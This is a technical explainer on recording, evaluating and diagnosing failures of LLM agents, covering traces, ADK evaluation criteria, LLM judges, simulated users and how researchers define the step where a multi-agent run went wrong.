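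Chen and colleagues avoided most of the privacy problem by using public benchmark tasks and a browser with no personal profile. They then ran an automatic filter for file paths and personal identifiers and inspected every trace by hand before release. Manual inspection is feasible for 220 runs, but not for a company whose agent has thousands of conversations a day.

Companies can instead *redact* the text, removing or replacing sensitive parts before storage. Zhu and Pu's zero scores on TraceElephant show the risk of replacing everything. In the refund case, the customer's name and address are irrelevant to the mistake, but the diagnosis depends on "45 days" and "30-day window", which a filter that removed all dates and durations would delete. For identifiers, a consistent substitute is better than a blank. If every mention of order 8841 becomes `ORDER_A`, a developer can still check that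 the agent looked up and refunded the same order.

Redaction can also prevent exact replay. Once a filter has altered a saved tool result, the next prompt built from it will differ from the original, and so will the prompt's hash. A team that wants both redaction and exact replay may need to keep the original text in a restricted store and give most developers the redacted copy.

For production, OpenTelemetry recommends the same separation as Google Cloud, with the text in its own store and a reference to it on the span. An engineer investigating slow responses can then use the trace without access to customers' conversations.

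### Storage and delay

Recording the full input to every model call takes much more space than the length of the conversation suggests, because each input normally includes the history so far. Suppose a run has 25 model calls and each adds 2,000 tokens to the history. The last prompt is 50,000 tokens long, but the 25 prompts together come to 650,000. At about four bytes per token, that is 2.6 megabytes per run, or 26 gigabytes a day for a system that does 10,000 runs daily.

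Most of this is repetition. A recorder could store each message once and keep, for each model call, an ordered list of the messages it contained. That would take about 0.2 megabytes per run, plus the lists. The lists are needed because software sometimes shortens the history or gives different agents different parts of it, so without them a developer would have to guess which messages the model had received.

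Recording can also slow the agent down. An earlier OpenTelemetry document, *Semantic conventions for generative AI events*, lists performance, privacy and data size as reasons not to record message text by default. The delay depends partly on whether the agent waits for each upload to finish. Uploading in the background lets the agent carry on, but a crash may then lose the last few steps, which may be the ones that explain the failure.

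### Keeping the runs that fail

*Sampling* also saves space by keeping only some of the traces. A random sample is fine for measuring typical speed, but it discards most of the rare failures. If an agent runs 100,000 times a day and 1 in 1,000 runs fails, a 1% sample keeps, on average, only one of the 100 failures.

Sampling software often selects which runs to record as they begin, before it is possible to tell which will fail. For sampling decisions about model calls, OpenTelemetry recommends making available the type of operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port. These attributes don't predict whether the agent will make a mistake such as misreading a refund policy.

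A better rule for diagnosis is to wait until the run has ended, then keep every failed run and a random share of the rest. This only works if something identifies the failures. A rule based on error status would discard the late refund, since every span in that trace looked normal. Database checks and customer complaints can identify such cases, but a complaint may come weeks later, so the team must keep the text of all runs for at least that long. The random share helps the team find failures that nobody reported and compare failed runs with successful ones.

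OpenTelemetry's conventions give partial protection. Developers can add a *hook*, a piece of their own code that receives the full text of each model call, and the instrumentation should run it even when sampling drops the span. The hook should also save the span's identifiers, or the developer will have the text without knowing where in the run it belongs.

### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and helping the organisations that use it to monitor its operation.

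The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product-safety laws.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't mention prompts, model calls or tool calls, so an agent's provider has to decide which of these are relevant events.

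## How do automated test scenarios show that a step went wrong?

A *test scenario* is a prepared input with criteria for judging the agent's steps or answer. A developer who already suspects the late refund can find the bad decision in its trace, but test scenarios help find mistakes that nobody suspects yet. ADK calls a test scenario an *eval case*. Its Python version can save scenarios from real conversations, run them against a new version of the agent and score the results.

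### Turning a good session into a test

A test scenario usually starts as a conversation that went well. In Google's ADK, the developer talks to the agent in the `adk web` interface, opens the Eval tab and clicks "Add current session". ADK saves the user's messages, the agent's replies, and the tool calls with their arguments. Those calls become the *reference trajectory*, the list of calls the agent is expected to make in the test.

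The late refund would make a bad reference, since the saved list would include the mistaken refund. The developer could correct the agent's instructions, repeat the conversation and save the new session, or write the scenario by hand:

| Part of the scenario | Content for the late refund |
|---|---|
| User's message | "I'd like a refund for order 8841." |
| Expected tool calls | `look_up_order` for order 8841, then `check_refund_policy` |
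| Expected reply | A refusal that mentions the 30-day window |
| Starting conditions | An order database in which order 8841 arrived 45 days ago |

The correct tool calls depend on the scenario's starting data. If the parcel had arrived 12 days ago, the agent should also have called `issue_refund`. Google Cloud's *Agent evaluation* describes a simulator that intercepts chosen tool calls and returns prepared data or an error. With it, the developer could set the delivery to 45 days ago in one scenario and 12 days ago in another. An agent that refunds everyone would pass the 12-day scenario, so the team needs the 45-day scenario too.

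Next, the developer sets a minimum score for each criterion, either with sliders in the web interface or in a configuration file. These are the defaults:

```json
{
  "criteria": {
    "tool_trajectory_avg_score": 1.0,
    "response_match_score": 0.8
  }
}
```

The first criterion compares tool calls. The second uses ROUGE-1, which counts the words that the reply shares with the expected reply. ROUGE-1 is fast and free, but the default threshold of 0.8 is high. Google's *Evaluating Agents with ADK*, a tutorial about a customer-service agent, uses 0.5 instead and reports four passing runs that scored between 0.55 and 0.68 on wording. The default would have failed all four, including a rerun of a conversation the developer had just saved. Word counting can also be too lenient, since a reply with $53 instead of $35 differs by only one word. ADK's alternative, `final_response_match_v2`, uses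 an LLM judge to decide whether the two replies mean the same thing.

The developer can run the scenarios from the web interface, with the `adk eval` command, or through pytest, a common Python testing tool. A team that uses pytest can have its build system block a release when a scenario fails. In the web interface, hovering over a "Fail" label shows the expected and actual outputs side by side. The developer can then open the Trace tab to read the model's input and output around the first difference.

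ADK also has a stricter test for code changes, `adk conformance test`. It compares the agent's model requests, responses and tool calls with a recorded baseline and fails if they don't match.

These tests depend on the saved session being sound. In the tutorial, a customer asks for a refund on a damaged order and the agent replies that it has refunded $35. Google tells developers to check the trace before saving the session, because the agent could have given the same reply by guessing the amount without calling the database tool. The tutorial calls this a "lucky hallucination". If the developer saved that session, an agent that later looked up the amount properly would fail an exact comparison for making an extra call. If the reference includes the lookup, a run that guesses fails because the call is missing. In a similar example from the tutorial, an agent that should have called `lookup_order`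 and then `issue_refund` went straight to the refund and scored 0.0.

### Matching tool calls against the expected list

ADK's *Evaluation Criteria* defines three ways to calculate `tool_trajectory_avg_score`. `EXACT`, the default, requires only the expected calls, with the same arguments and in the same order. `IN_ORDER` requires every expected call in the expected order but allows other calls in between. `ANY_ORDER` requires every expected call in any order and also allows extra ones. Each turn (one user message and the agent's work on it) scores 1 or 0, and the scenario's score is the average over its turns.

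In the late refund, the expected calls are `look_up_order` and `check_refund_policy`, and the agent adds `issue_refund`. Suppose the customer then asks a second question, which the agent handles with exactly the expected calls:

| Match type | Turn 1: late refund | Turn 2: correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| `EXACT` | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| `IN_ORDER` | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| `ANY_ORDER` | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Both looser settings give full marks to a run in which the agent did everything on the list but also paid out money against the shop's policy. They check only that the listed actions were done, so the extra payment doesn't lower the score.

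`EXACT` catches the refund, but the scenario could still pass if the threshold is low. The tutorial sets the threshold at 0.8 and explains it as requiring an 80% match. Each turn scores 0 or 1, so a scenario with one turn must score 1 to pass, but a scenario with five turns can pass with one completely wrong turn.

Other tools count extra calls differently. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* offers separate scores for *precision*, the share of the agent's calls that are on the expected list, and *recall*, the share of the expected calls that the agent made. The run with the late refund has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 2/3 because of the extra call. Pydantic's evaluation library combines precision and recall into one score, here 0.8. LangChain's library has a "subset" mode that fails a run if it contains a call that isn't in the reference. This mode would fail the run with the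 late refund but pass one that skipped the policy check.

None of these scores depends on what the extra call does. A harmless second call to `look_up_order` would also give a precision of 2/3. If a particular call must never happen in a scenario, the developer can test for it directly. Google Cloud's `trajectory_single_tool_use` returns 1 if the agent used a named tool and 0 if it didn't, so any score above 0 for `issue_refund` would reveal the mistake.

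For an order that does qualify for a refund, `IN_ORDER` may be the better choice, because the policy check has to come before the refund but an extra lookup does no harm. ADK lets each folder of test files have its own configuration, so a team can keep strict and loose scenarios in separate folders.

### When another path is also right

Strict matching has the opposite problem, as the tutorial's handwritten refund scenario shows. The scenario expects a single call, `issue_refund`, with the reason "damaged". The configuration file doesn't set a match type, so `EXACT` applies. An agent would score 0 if it first looked up the customer's purchases, as the agent does in the tutorial's saved session, or if it gave the reason as "arrived damaged".

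Many tasks have several valid paths. *EnvFactory* (2026), which describes a system for training agents to use tools, gives two common reasons. An agent can often make independent read-only calls in any order, and a setting such as the maximum number of results can vary without affecting the answer.

*GISAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on mapping and other geographic tasks, and shows that partial matches can be misleading. Agents performed 68% to 83% of the required operations but solved only 12% to 33% of the tasks. Across models, the two measures had a correlation of 0.99. A trajectory score can therefore rank models well but still be a poor guide to whether a particular run succeeded. The benchmark reports this score only as a diagnostic and judges success by checking the output.

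One remedy is to build the reference from several successful runs. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) takes the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs on a task and measures how much another run's set of tools overlaps with them. It ignores the order of the tools because including order added noise without making the measure more sensitive. Ignoring order would be a poor choice for refunds, where the agent has to check the policy before issuing the refund.

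Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) took the order of steps into account in *AgentLens*, a study of 1,815 runs of a coding agent on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using eight models released between 2024 and 2026. For each task, they merged several passing runs into a graph in which runs that began the same way shared a path until their approaches differed. The software labelled each action as exploring, editing, testing or bookkeeping, then scored other runs on how well they matched the graph and how sensibly they moved between these activities.

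The score separated passing from failing runs only moderately. Its AUROC was 0.77, which means a randomly chosen failing run would outscore a randomly chosen passing one almost a quarter of the time. A simpler method, which compared each run with every available passing run and kept the best match, did slightly better at 0.81. In a check on one task, the choice of reference runs accounted for 64% of the variation in scores.

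Some of this disagreement is useful, since a trajectory score is meant to find runs that reached a good outcome by a weak path. Sahoo and colleagues classed 122 of the 1,136 passing runs, or 10.7%, as "Lucky Passes". In 42 of them, the agent repeated similar attempts until one worked. In another 41, it made a partial fix that passed because the tests were incomplete. But 15 of the 122 were valid solutions that took a different approach, so about one in eight of these low scores was undeserved.

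Detours are also common in runs that succeed. In *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate software through its graphical interface, 51% of 1,294 successful runs contained at least one deviation or loop. A mismatch with the reference is a good reason to read the trace, but it doesn't prove that the agent made a harmful mistake.

### Criteria that need no reference trajectory

A *rubric* is a written requirement that a judge can mark as met or not met. With `rubric_based_tool_use_quality_v1`, an LLM judge checks the agent's tool calls against each rubric several times, and ADK takes the majority verdict. The score for a turn is the share of rubrics the agent satisfied.

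The refund agent could have two rubrics:

- The agent calls `check_refund_policy` before `issue_refund`.
- The agent calls `issue_refund` only if the delivery date is within the return window.

The late refund satisfies the first rubric and breaks the second, so it scores 0.5. An agent that looked up the order twice, or checked the policy first, would lose no points. But the average can hide a serious failure. With ten rubrics and a threshold of 0.8, an agent could break the rule about late refunds, satisfy the other nine and pass with 0.9. A team can prevent this by giving rules about money their own criterion or by requiring a score of 1.0.

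Some requirements apply to a whole conversation. In *How to Evaluate Live & Voice Agents in ADK*, Allen (2026) tests a telephone agent that reminds patients of appointments. One rubric requires the agent to confirm the caller's name and date of birth before it discloses any details. The judge reads the complete conversation and gives one verdict per rubric. ADK marks the earlier turns `NOT_EVALUATED` and puts the score on the last turn. If the agent disclosed the appointment in its second reply, the failing score would still appear there, on the last turn, and the developer would have to search the earlier turns for the cause.

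Writing good rubrics takes time, so Google's hosted evaluation service can generate them from the scenario, the agent's instructions and its tool definitions. The service returns a verdict and a reason for each rubric, according to Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA*. It can also group failures by type, and the developer can open the full trace of any failed case.

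Another criterion, `hallucinations_v1`, checks whether the information the agent received supports its statements. ADK splits the reply into sentences, and a judge labels each one as supported, unsupported, contradictory, disputed or not applicable. The score is the share of sentences labeled supported or not applicable. By default the judge checks only the final reply, but developers can include intermediate messages.

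This check would catch the guessed refund amount, even if the guess was right, as long as no tool result or message contained the figure. It would miss the late refund because the agent's closing message matched the tool's result. The check covers what the agent said about its actions, so a rubric or a reference trajectory is needed to judge whether the agent should have taken them.

### How far to trust a rubric judge

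Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models as judges on 2,458 human-labeled cases. Of these, 843 involved coding-agent trajectories averaging 49,000 tokens. They scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on satisfied rubrics and on unsatisfied ones, so guessing scores 50%.

The best judge on coding trajectories, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4, close to the human annotators' average of 90.5 against the final labels. Scores on tool-use rubrics varied widely, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 90.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.1 and the small GPT-OSS-20B at 59.2. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but a team should still test its own judge on tool-use rubrics before relying on it.

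Judges' two typical mistakes were accepting partial evidence as full compliance and adding requirements that weren't in the rubric. In the case of the late refund, a judge making the first mistake could see the policy check but overlook its result.

The judge's accuracy also depends on how a team runs it. When Peng and colleagues put four or five rubrics about a coding trajectory into one request, every judge they tested did worse, often by more than ten points. Repeating the judgment and taking a majority vote helped, but most of the gain came within three to five votes. ADK's sample configurations use five votes. More votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time, but a second model might, since leading judges shared only about a fifth of their errors on coding trajectories.

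Smaller validation studies report better results. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents, the judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of rubrics across 100 runs. In *ClawTrack* (2026), the judge's scores for 50 individual turns correlated at 0.91 with human experts' scores, and agreement was lowest on whether the agent had verified its results sufficiently. In *iOSWorld* (2026), the judge agreed with annotators in 89% of 128 runs on whether the task had succeeded. Each study validated its own judge on its own rubrics, so these figures may not carry over to a different agent. Raw agreement can also look high when most rubrics have the same answer, a problem that balanced accuracy avoids.

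### Simulated users

A fixed script of user replies stops working when the agent asks an unexpected question. For example, one version of the agent may ask a customer for an order number and a reason together, while another may ask for them separately. ADK 1.18.0 and later can use a language model to play the user instead.

According to ADK's *User simulation*, the developer writes the opening message and a plan, such as asking for a refund on a late order and objecting once if the agent refuses. A *persona* controls how the simulated user behaves. For example, the built-in "expert" volunteers details and corrects the agent's mistakes, while the "novice" waits to be asked for details and doesn't correct mistakes. The conversation ends when the simulator decides the plan is complete, or after 20 user messages by default.

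The conversation can take a different course each time, so developers can't compare it with a fixed list of expected calls or replies. Instead, they use criteria that don't need a reference answer, such as rubrics and the grounding check.

A scenario can also fail because the simulated user made a mistake, such as giving the wrong order number. ADK's `per_turn_user_simulator_quality_v1` metric checks that the user's first message matches the prescribed opening, then uses an LLM judge to check each later message against the plan and persona. The score is the share of valid messages. Developers should check it before attributing a failed scenario to the agent.

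A simulator can follow its plan perfectly and still behave unlike a real customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. On a 0-to-100 scale of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. Simulators were more cooperative, supplied more information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made an error. This made the tasks easier and raised agents' success rates above those with real people. The simulators ran on models from 2025 and earlier, but more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

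*Lost in Simulation* (2026) likewise found that tests with simulated users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult τ-bench retail tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. Switching the model that simulated the user changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

*AppWorld-UL* (2026) is more favourable about simulated users. Reviewers judged only 4 of 312 simulated replies incorrect, and changing the simulator's model made little difference to the agent's score. But the reviewers checked one reply at a time, asking whether a person with the same information would respond similarly. A simulator could do well on that test and still be too patient over a whole conversation. Tests of the refund agent might then miss an important failure, since an angry customer who keeps insisting may be what leads it to break the policy.

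### From a failed score to a step

ADK's criteria differ in how much they narrow the search:

| Criterion | Most specific result |
|---|---|
| `tool_trajectory_avg_score` | A score for each turn; comparing the two lists shows which call differs |
| `rubric_based_tool_use_quality_v1` | A verdict on each rubric for each turn |
| `hallucinations_v1` | Labels for individual sentences, which ADK combines into a score |
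| `per_turn_user_simulator_quality_v1` | A verdict on each message from the simulated user, combined into a score |
| `rubric_based_multi_turn_trajectory_quality_v1` | A verdict on each rubric for the whole conversation |
| `multi_turn_task_success_v1`, `multi_turn_trajectory_quality_v1`, `multi_turn_tool_use_quality_v1` | One score for the whole conversation |

ADK also reports the number of tool calls, model calls and tokens for every scenario, along with its duration. These figures never cause a scenario to fail, but a sudden rise in model calls often means that the agent is looping.

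Only the trajectory comparison points directly to a particular call. In the late refund, that call is `issue_refund`, and its parent link in the trace leads to the model call that requested it, which is where the mistake was. Other cases require reading more of the trace. If `look_up_order` had returned the wrong delivery date and the agent had refunded the order because of it, the comparison would still single out `issue_refund` rather than the lookup where the fault began, because it ignores what the tools return.

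A team can also score past runs. MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking experiments, can apply ADK's trajectory comparison to the tool calls in recorded traces, according to ADK's documentation. The team still has to supply the expected calls for each run.

### Why one pass is weak evidence

Two runs of the same scenario can differ, so a single pass may be luck. An agent that passes a scenario 90% of the time will usually pass a test that runs it once, but its chance of passing eight independent runs in a row is only 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

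Finding rare failures takes many runs. If an agent fails about 10% of the time, a team needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Even eight passes out of eight are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%, at the 95% confidence level. In ADK's pytest function, `num_runs` sets the number of runs, and the tutorial leaves it at 1.

If a team has 50 scenarios and the agent passes each one 98% of the time, all 50 will pass together in only 36% of attempts. A build system that requires a perfect result would block most releases even if nothing had changed. Rerunning failed scenarios until they pass would hide real failures, so it is better to run each scenario several times and set a minimum pass rate. The team may still want to investigate every instance of a mistake such as paying out a forbidden refund.

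This arithmetic applies to one scenario at a time. Developers can't raise an average pass rate over different tasks to a power, because an agent may solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. In Bjarnason and colleagues' runs, DeepSWE-preview solved 15.5% of software issues on all five attempts. If every issue had been equally hard, the expected figure based on its single-attempt rate would have been only about 0.5%. Teams should therefore record the pass rate of each scenario separately and keep the traces of both passing and failing runs. When a scenario passes only some of the time, developers can compare the two kinds of trace and look for where they diverge.

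## Which step counts as the one where the agent went off track?

Comparing a failed run with a successful one shows where they diverge, but the agent may have gone wrong before or after that point. In the late refund case, any sensible definition leads to the same model call, because the agent made one bad decision and nobody had the job of checking it.

Finding the step where the agent went off track is harder in longer runs because they contain many mistakes. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found 295 failures in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, or nearly seven per run. They counted any point where an agent made no progress toward a correct outcome, and the agents recovered from some of these failures. Researchers have at least four ways of choosing one step from such a list, and these methods don't always lead to the same step.

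### Four definitions

The simplest choice is the earliest step where a reader of the log can see a mistake. This choice doesn't depend on what happened next, so using it can mean blaming an agent for an error that the system later corrected.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the *decisive error*, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. If a run has several, they choose the earliest. Their dataset, Who&When, uses this definition.

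Barke and colleagues look for the "critical failure", the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover.

For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues count the earliest step at which failure became inevitable as the one where the agent went off track, taking each agent's job into account. If a later agent is responsible for checking the work, they treat the run as recoverable until that agent fails to catch the error.

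Suppose an agent invents a town's population at step 4. A second agent, whose job is to verify facts, approves the figure at step 6, and a third puts it in the final answer at step 8.

| Definition | Faulty step | Why |
|---|---|---|
| First visible mistake | 4 | The invented figure is the first thing wrong in the log. |
| Earliest decisive error | 4 | Correcting step 4 or step 6 would rescue the run, and step 4 comes first. |
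| First failure without recovery | 4 or 6 | The answer depends on how one reads the definition. |
| Missed check | 6 | The verifier could still have saved the run until it approved the figure. |

The third row has two answers because Barke and colleagues word their definition in two ways. One wording is "the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover", which is step 4 because the system never recovered from the invented figure. The other is the "first unrecoverable failure". Recovery was still possible at step 4, so under that wording the answer is step 6.

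Now suppose the verifier catches the invented figure and the first agent looks up the right one, but at step 9 another agent copies it wrongly into the final answer. The first visible mistake is still at step 4, even though it has been corrected. Under the other three definitions, the run would normally have gone off track at step 9.

The choice of step affects what a developer fixes. A developer who labels step 4 as the error might give the first agent a better way to look up facts, while one who labels step 6 might improve the verifier, which could also catch invented facts from other agents.

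Chen and colleagues' formal definition is stricter than their example because it requires every feasible continuation of the run to fail. After the verifier's mistake at step 6, the agent writing the answer might still recheck the population, even though that isn't its job. If that counts as a feasible continuation, failure was not inevitable until step 8. Their annotators therefore had to judge which agent should have caught the error, and the formula doesn't include that judgment.

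### The Who&When formula

Zhang and colleagues write a mistake as a pair (i, t), meaning that agent i took a wrong action at step t. For a run τ, Z(τ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The symbol τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ stands for the same run with that one wrong action replaced by a correct one. In slightly simplified notation, the definition is:

```
Δ(i,t) = 1   if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0
Δ(i,t) = 0   otherwise

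C(τ)     = all pairs (i,t) with Δ(i,t) = 1
(i*,t*)  = the pair in C(τ) with the smallest t
```

An error is decisive if the original run failed and correcting that error makes the run succeed. C(τ) is the set of all decisive errors in the run, and the earliest one gives the responsible agent, i*, and the faulty step, t*.

The result depends heavily on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues keep the earlier steps unchanged and have the later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means every agent acts correctly from then on. Correcting the invented population at step 4 would then also remove the unrelated copying error at step 9. Even a harmless early slip would count as decisive, so the earliest decisive error would often be the first mistake.

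*Who Broke the System?* (2026) has a stricter version, which replaces the wrong action with an ideal one and then lets the same agents continue under their usual policies. *ReCast* also defines the corrected run as one the system re-executes from that step. In this version the copying error could happen again, so correcting step 4 would not necessarily rescue the run. A yes-or-no formula also cannot represent a correction that works in six reruns out of ten.

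A run may also have no decisive error. For example, an agent that has to add two invoices might misread both amounts. Correcting either mistake alone would leave the total wrong, assuming the agent would misread the second invoice again after the first was corrected. *Who Broke the System?* allows for this by defining a decisive step only when at least one step qualifies, whereas Who&When has a label for every run.

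### Which corrections should count?

Many agent benchmarks ask for a short answer, such as a name or a number. Replacing the agent's last message with the right answer would make almost any failed run on these benchmarks succeed, but it wouldn't help much in finding what went wrong. Choosing the earliest decisive error usually avoids picking the last step. But stating the right answer at step 1 would also have made the run succeed, so without a limit on what counts as a correction, the earliest decisive error would always be step 1.

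The formula avoids this only because it applies only to actions already judged to be mistakes. Zhang and colleagues give little guidance on what counts as a mistake beyond the example of wrong reasoning.

Later work limits which corrections count. In *DeFA* (2026), a language model compares possible causes and must consider whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point. *ReCast* also requires the correction to be feasible. For example, if an agent hasn't opened a document, opening it is a feasible correction, but stating what it contains is not.

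*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) allows one replacement action and discards any free text in it, such as a stated reason, so the correction can't pass the agent an answer or a plan. Its tasks also involve refunds, cancellations and stock changes, which a better closing message can't undo. Under these rules, forcing a strong model to make its correction at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 percentage points.

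Labelled datasets can also be skewed towards the last step. Canale and Soulis cite a 2026 finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always naming the last step matches the label 67% to 96% of the time on existing test suites. On failures where rerunning the agent could confirm the decisive step, the same guess did little better than chance. In TraceElephant, by contrast, most of the marked steps for Magentic-One and SWE-Agent are near the start of the run.

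Other papers use the same term with a different definition. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), which uses Who&When, describes the label as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) defines the decisive error as the step that introduced the error responsible for the failure. Neither definition requires that correcting the step would make the run succeed. For example, the first misread invoice contributed to the wrong total, but correcting it alone would not have produced the right one.

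### How people labelled the runs

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems. The tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of questions that require web searches and other tools. A step is one entry in a run's log, usually a message from one agent. Captain-Agent generated 126 of the systems, one for each task, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One and have up to 130 steps.

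Three experts divided the runs among themselves. For each run, they named one agent, one step and a reason, and noted whether they were unsure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, and discussed those cases until everyone agreed. They then checked one another's labels. The work took the experts 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, about 84 in total or 27 minutes per run.

Their written instructions differ from the formula. Annotators first had to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, then mark that agent's first mistake. Suppose a planning agent makes a small but decisive error at step 2, and a browsing agent makes a harmless slip at step 5 and a serious error at step 9. The formula gives step 2, while the instructions lead to the harmless slip at step 5. The instructions also told annotators to allow for "some subjectivity" and to name an agent even if none had made an obvious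 mistake.

The experts worked from the logs and did not run the corrected versions, so each label is a prediction about what would have happened. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that a reader can't tell from a finished log whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. For example, an agent might visit an unreliable website in every failed run but fail because it can't open PDF files.

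Researchers can know where an error began by planting it themselves. According to the same paper, a larger dataset called Who&When Pro has 12,326 labels from runs that researchers replayed exactly up to a chosen step, where they injected one error. This still doesn't settle which definition to use, because if a verifier later misses the planted error, Chen and colleagues' definition would put the fault at the verifier's step.

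### How well annotators agree

In TraceElephant, the annotators' agreement on the faulty step has an alpha of 0.64, just below the common minimum of about 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. Chen and colleagues call this agreement moderate to substantial. They write that they divided the runs among the annotators in the first round, so it is unclear how many of the 220 runs had more than one independent label.

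AgentRx reports a kappa of 0.89, but this is not comparable with TraceElephant's 0.64 because AgentRx gives no separate figure for steps. Cohen's kappa, like alpha, measures agreement beyond chance. Three annotators independently labelled 30 of the dataset's 170 runs, and the 0.89 is the average over the three pairs of annotators. The paper's introduction mentions it next to both step and cause labels, but the detailed account discusses only the taxonomy of nine error types and concludes that annotators used it consistently.

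Barke and colleagues' annotators spent 62.5 hours on the 170 runs. They marked every failure before choosing the critical one, so their annotations also include the failures they didn't choose. One Magentic-One run has 22 marked failures, most of them repeated attempts by the browsing agent to find the same information or by the planning agent to email someone.

Datasets also number their steps differently. Who&When splits Magentic-One's choice of the next speaker into several steps, according to Chen and colleagues, while TraceElephant counts each agent action once. In AgentRx, each step taken by Flash, an agent that investigates cloud-service incidents, follows a section of a troubleshooting guide and contains eight smaller steps on average. A prediction that misses the labeled step by one can therefore be much further off in one dataset than in another.

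### A second look at the Who&When labels

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined 29 of Who&When's Magentic-One runs on GAIA tasks, leaving out one with an ambiguous question. They considered the label uncertain in 14 of them. They found three causes, and some runs had more than one:

| Cause of uncertainty | Runs |
|---|---|
| The system made several attempts, each with its own possible error | 9 |
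| Two agents shared the fault | 5 |
| The marked step had no clear error | 7 |

Case 3 has the first two problems. The system had to find an entry from August 2015 in NASA's archive of astronomy pictures. On the first attempt, the browsing agent failed to scroll to the bottom of the page as instructed. Who&When marks this failure, at step 32, as the error. The system then made a new plan and tried a calendar. The planning agent told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. The third attempt repeated much of the first, and the fourth ended when a content filter blocked a model call at step 92. Correcting any of the first three attempts might have saved the run.

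In case 47, a file-handling agent failed to unzip a file at step 24. The system then switched to running its own code, which was wrong, and Who&When labels that code, at step 51, as the mistake. If unzipping the file would have led to the right answer, the formula should give step 24. The step 51 label fits better with the idea of a final failure from which the system didn't recover.

Barke and colleagues moved another Who&When label from step 3, where the browsing agent could not get the documents it needed, to step 33, where a file-handling agent tried to open a file that didn't exist. They moved it because the system had recovered from the earlier problems by switching agents.

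Ma and colleagues seem to describe the same run in their notes on case 20. They found no obvious error at step 3 and a possible one at step 24, when the system could not open a PDF. They thought two agents shared the fault at steps 30 to 32, where one asked for a paper that nobody had downloaded and the other made up a file path. The system then made a new plan and kept trying until a content filter stopped it at step 66. If this is the same run, the system may still have been able to recover even after the error at step 33.

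In five of the 15 labels that Ma and colleagues accepted, the marked step is a model call that a content filter blocked. The blocked call explains why the run stopped, but it may not count as a mistake by the agent. A developer would need to change the filter or how the system handles a refusal.

The figure of 14 out of 29 isn't an error rate for the whole dataset. Long runs with repeated planning have more candidate steps than Captain-Agent's runs of at most 10 steps. Ma and colleagues also weren't neutral reviewers, because they began their review after comparing the labels with language models' answers and were developing a method that doesn't rely on such labels. But they published notes on each case, and the competing explanations in cases 3 and 47 are easy to see there.

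### Accepting more than one answer

Ma and colleagues conclude that looking for a single faulty step is often the wrong task, because any one of several repairs can make the same failed run succeed. They split a run into its attempts, propose a possible error for each, and test each proposal by changing the run. In case 3, this would give the developer one possible error for the scrolling attempt and another for the calendar attempt.

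The labels in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) include several answers to this question. Three experts independently read 289 logs from Magentic-One and Captain-Agent. For every step, they recorded whether it helped cause the failure, and for the faulty steps they explained why and what the agent should have done. The dataset, MP-Bench, ranks steps by the share of experts who marked them as faulty, so those marked by all three come first.

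The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas about how to do the task. An expert who thinks the agent should have searched the web first may mark the decision to write code as the mistake, while another may accept that decision and mark a later bug in the code. Both explanations could help a developer, but a dataset with one label per case would count one of them as wrong.

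Votes don't show which repair would work, though. A step with one vote may be a subtle error that two experts missed, or the one who chose it may have misread the log. The experts' written reasons help a developer tell which happened.

Canale and Soulis instead give credit for any correction that makes the agent more likely to succeed, even if it comes after the original error. In the population example, a correction at either step 4 or step 6 could earn full credit. This method identifies useful places to intervene, which may not include the step where the error began. For example, a guard that blocks late refunds would fix the refund run but would not reveal why the model requested the refund.

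Even if several steps are accepted as answers, corrections still need limits. If a correction can contain the final answer, correcting nearly any step in a question-answering run would fix it, so the list of steps is no help. A team labelling its own failures could record where the error began, which later checks missed it, and which corrections were feasible. In the invented population example, the labels would then include both step 4 and step 6, and the developer could repair the lookup and the verifier.

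## What kinds of error do annotated traces contain?

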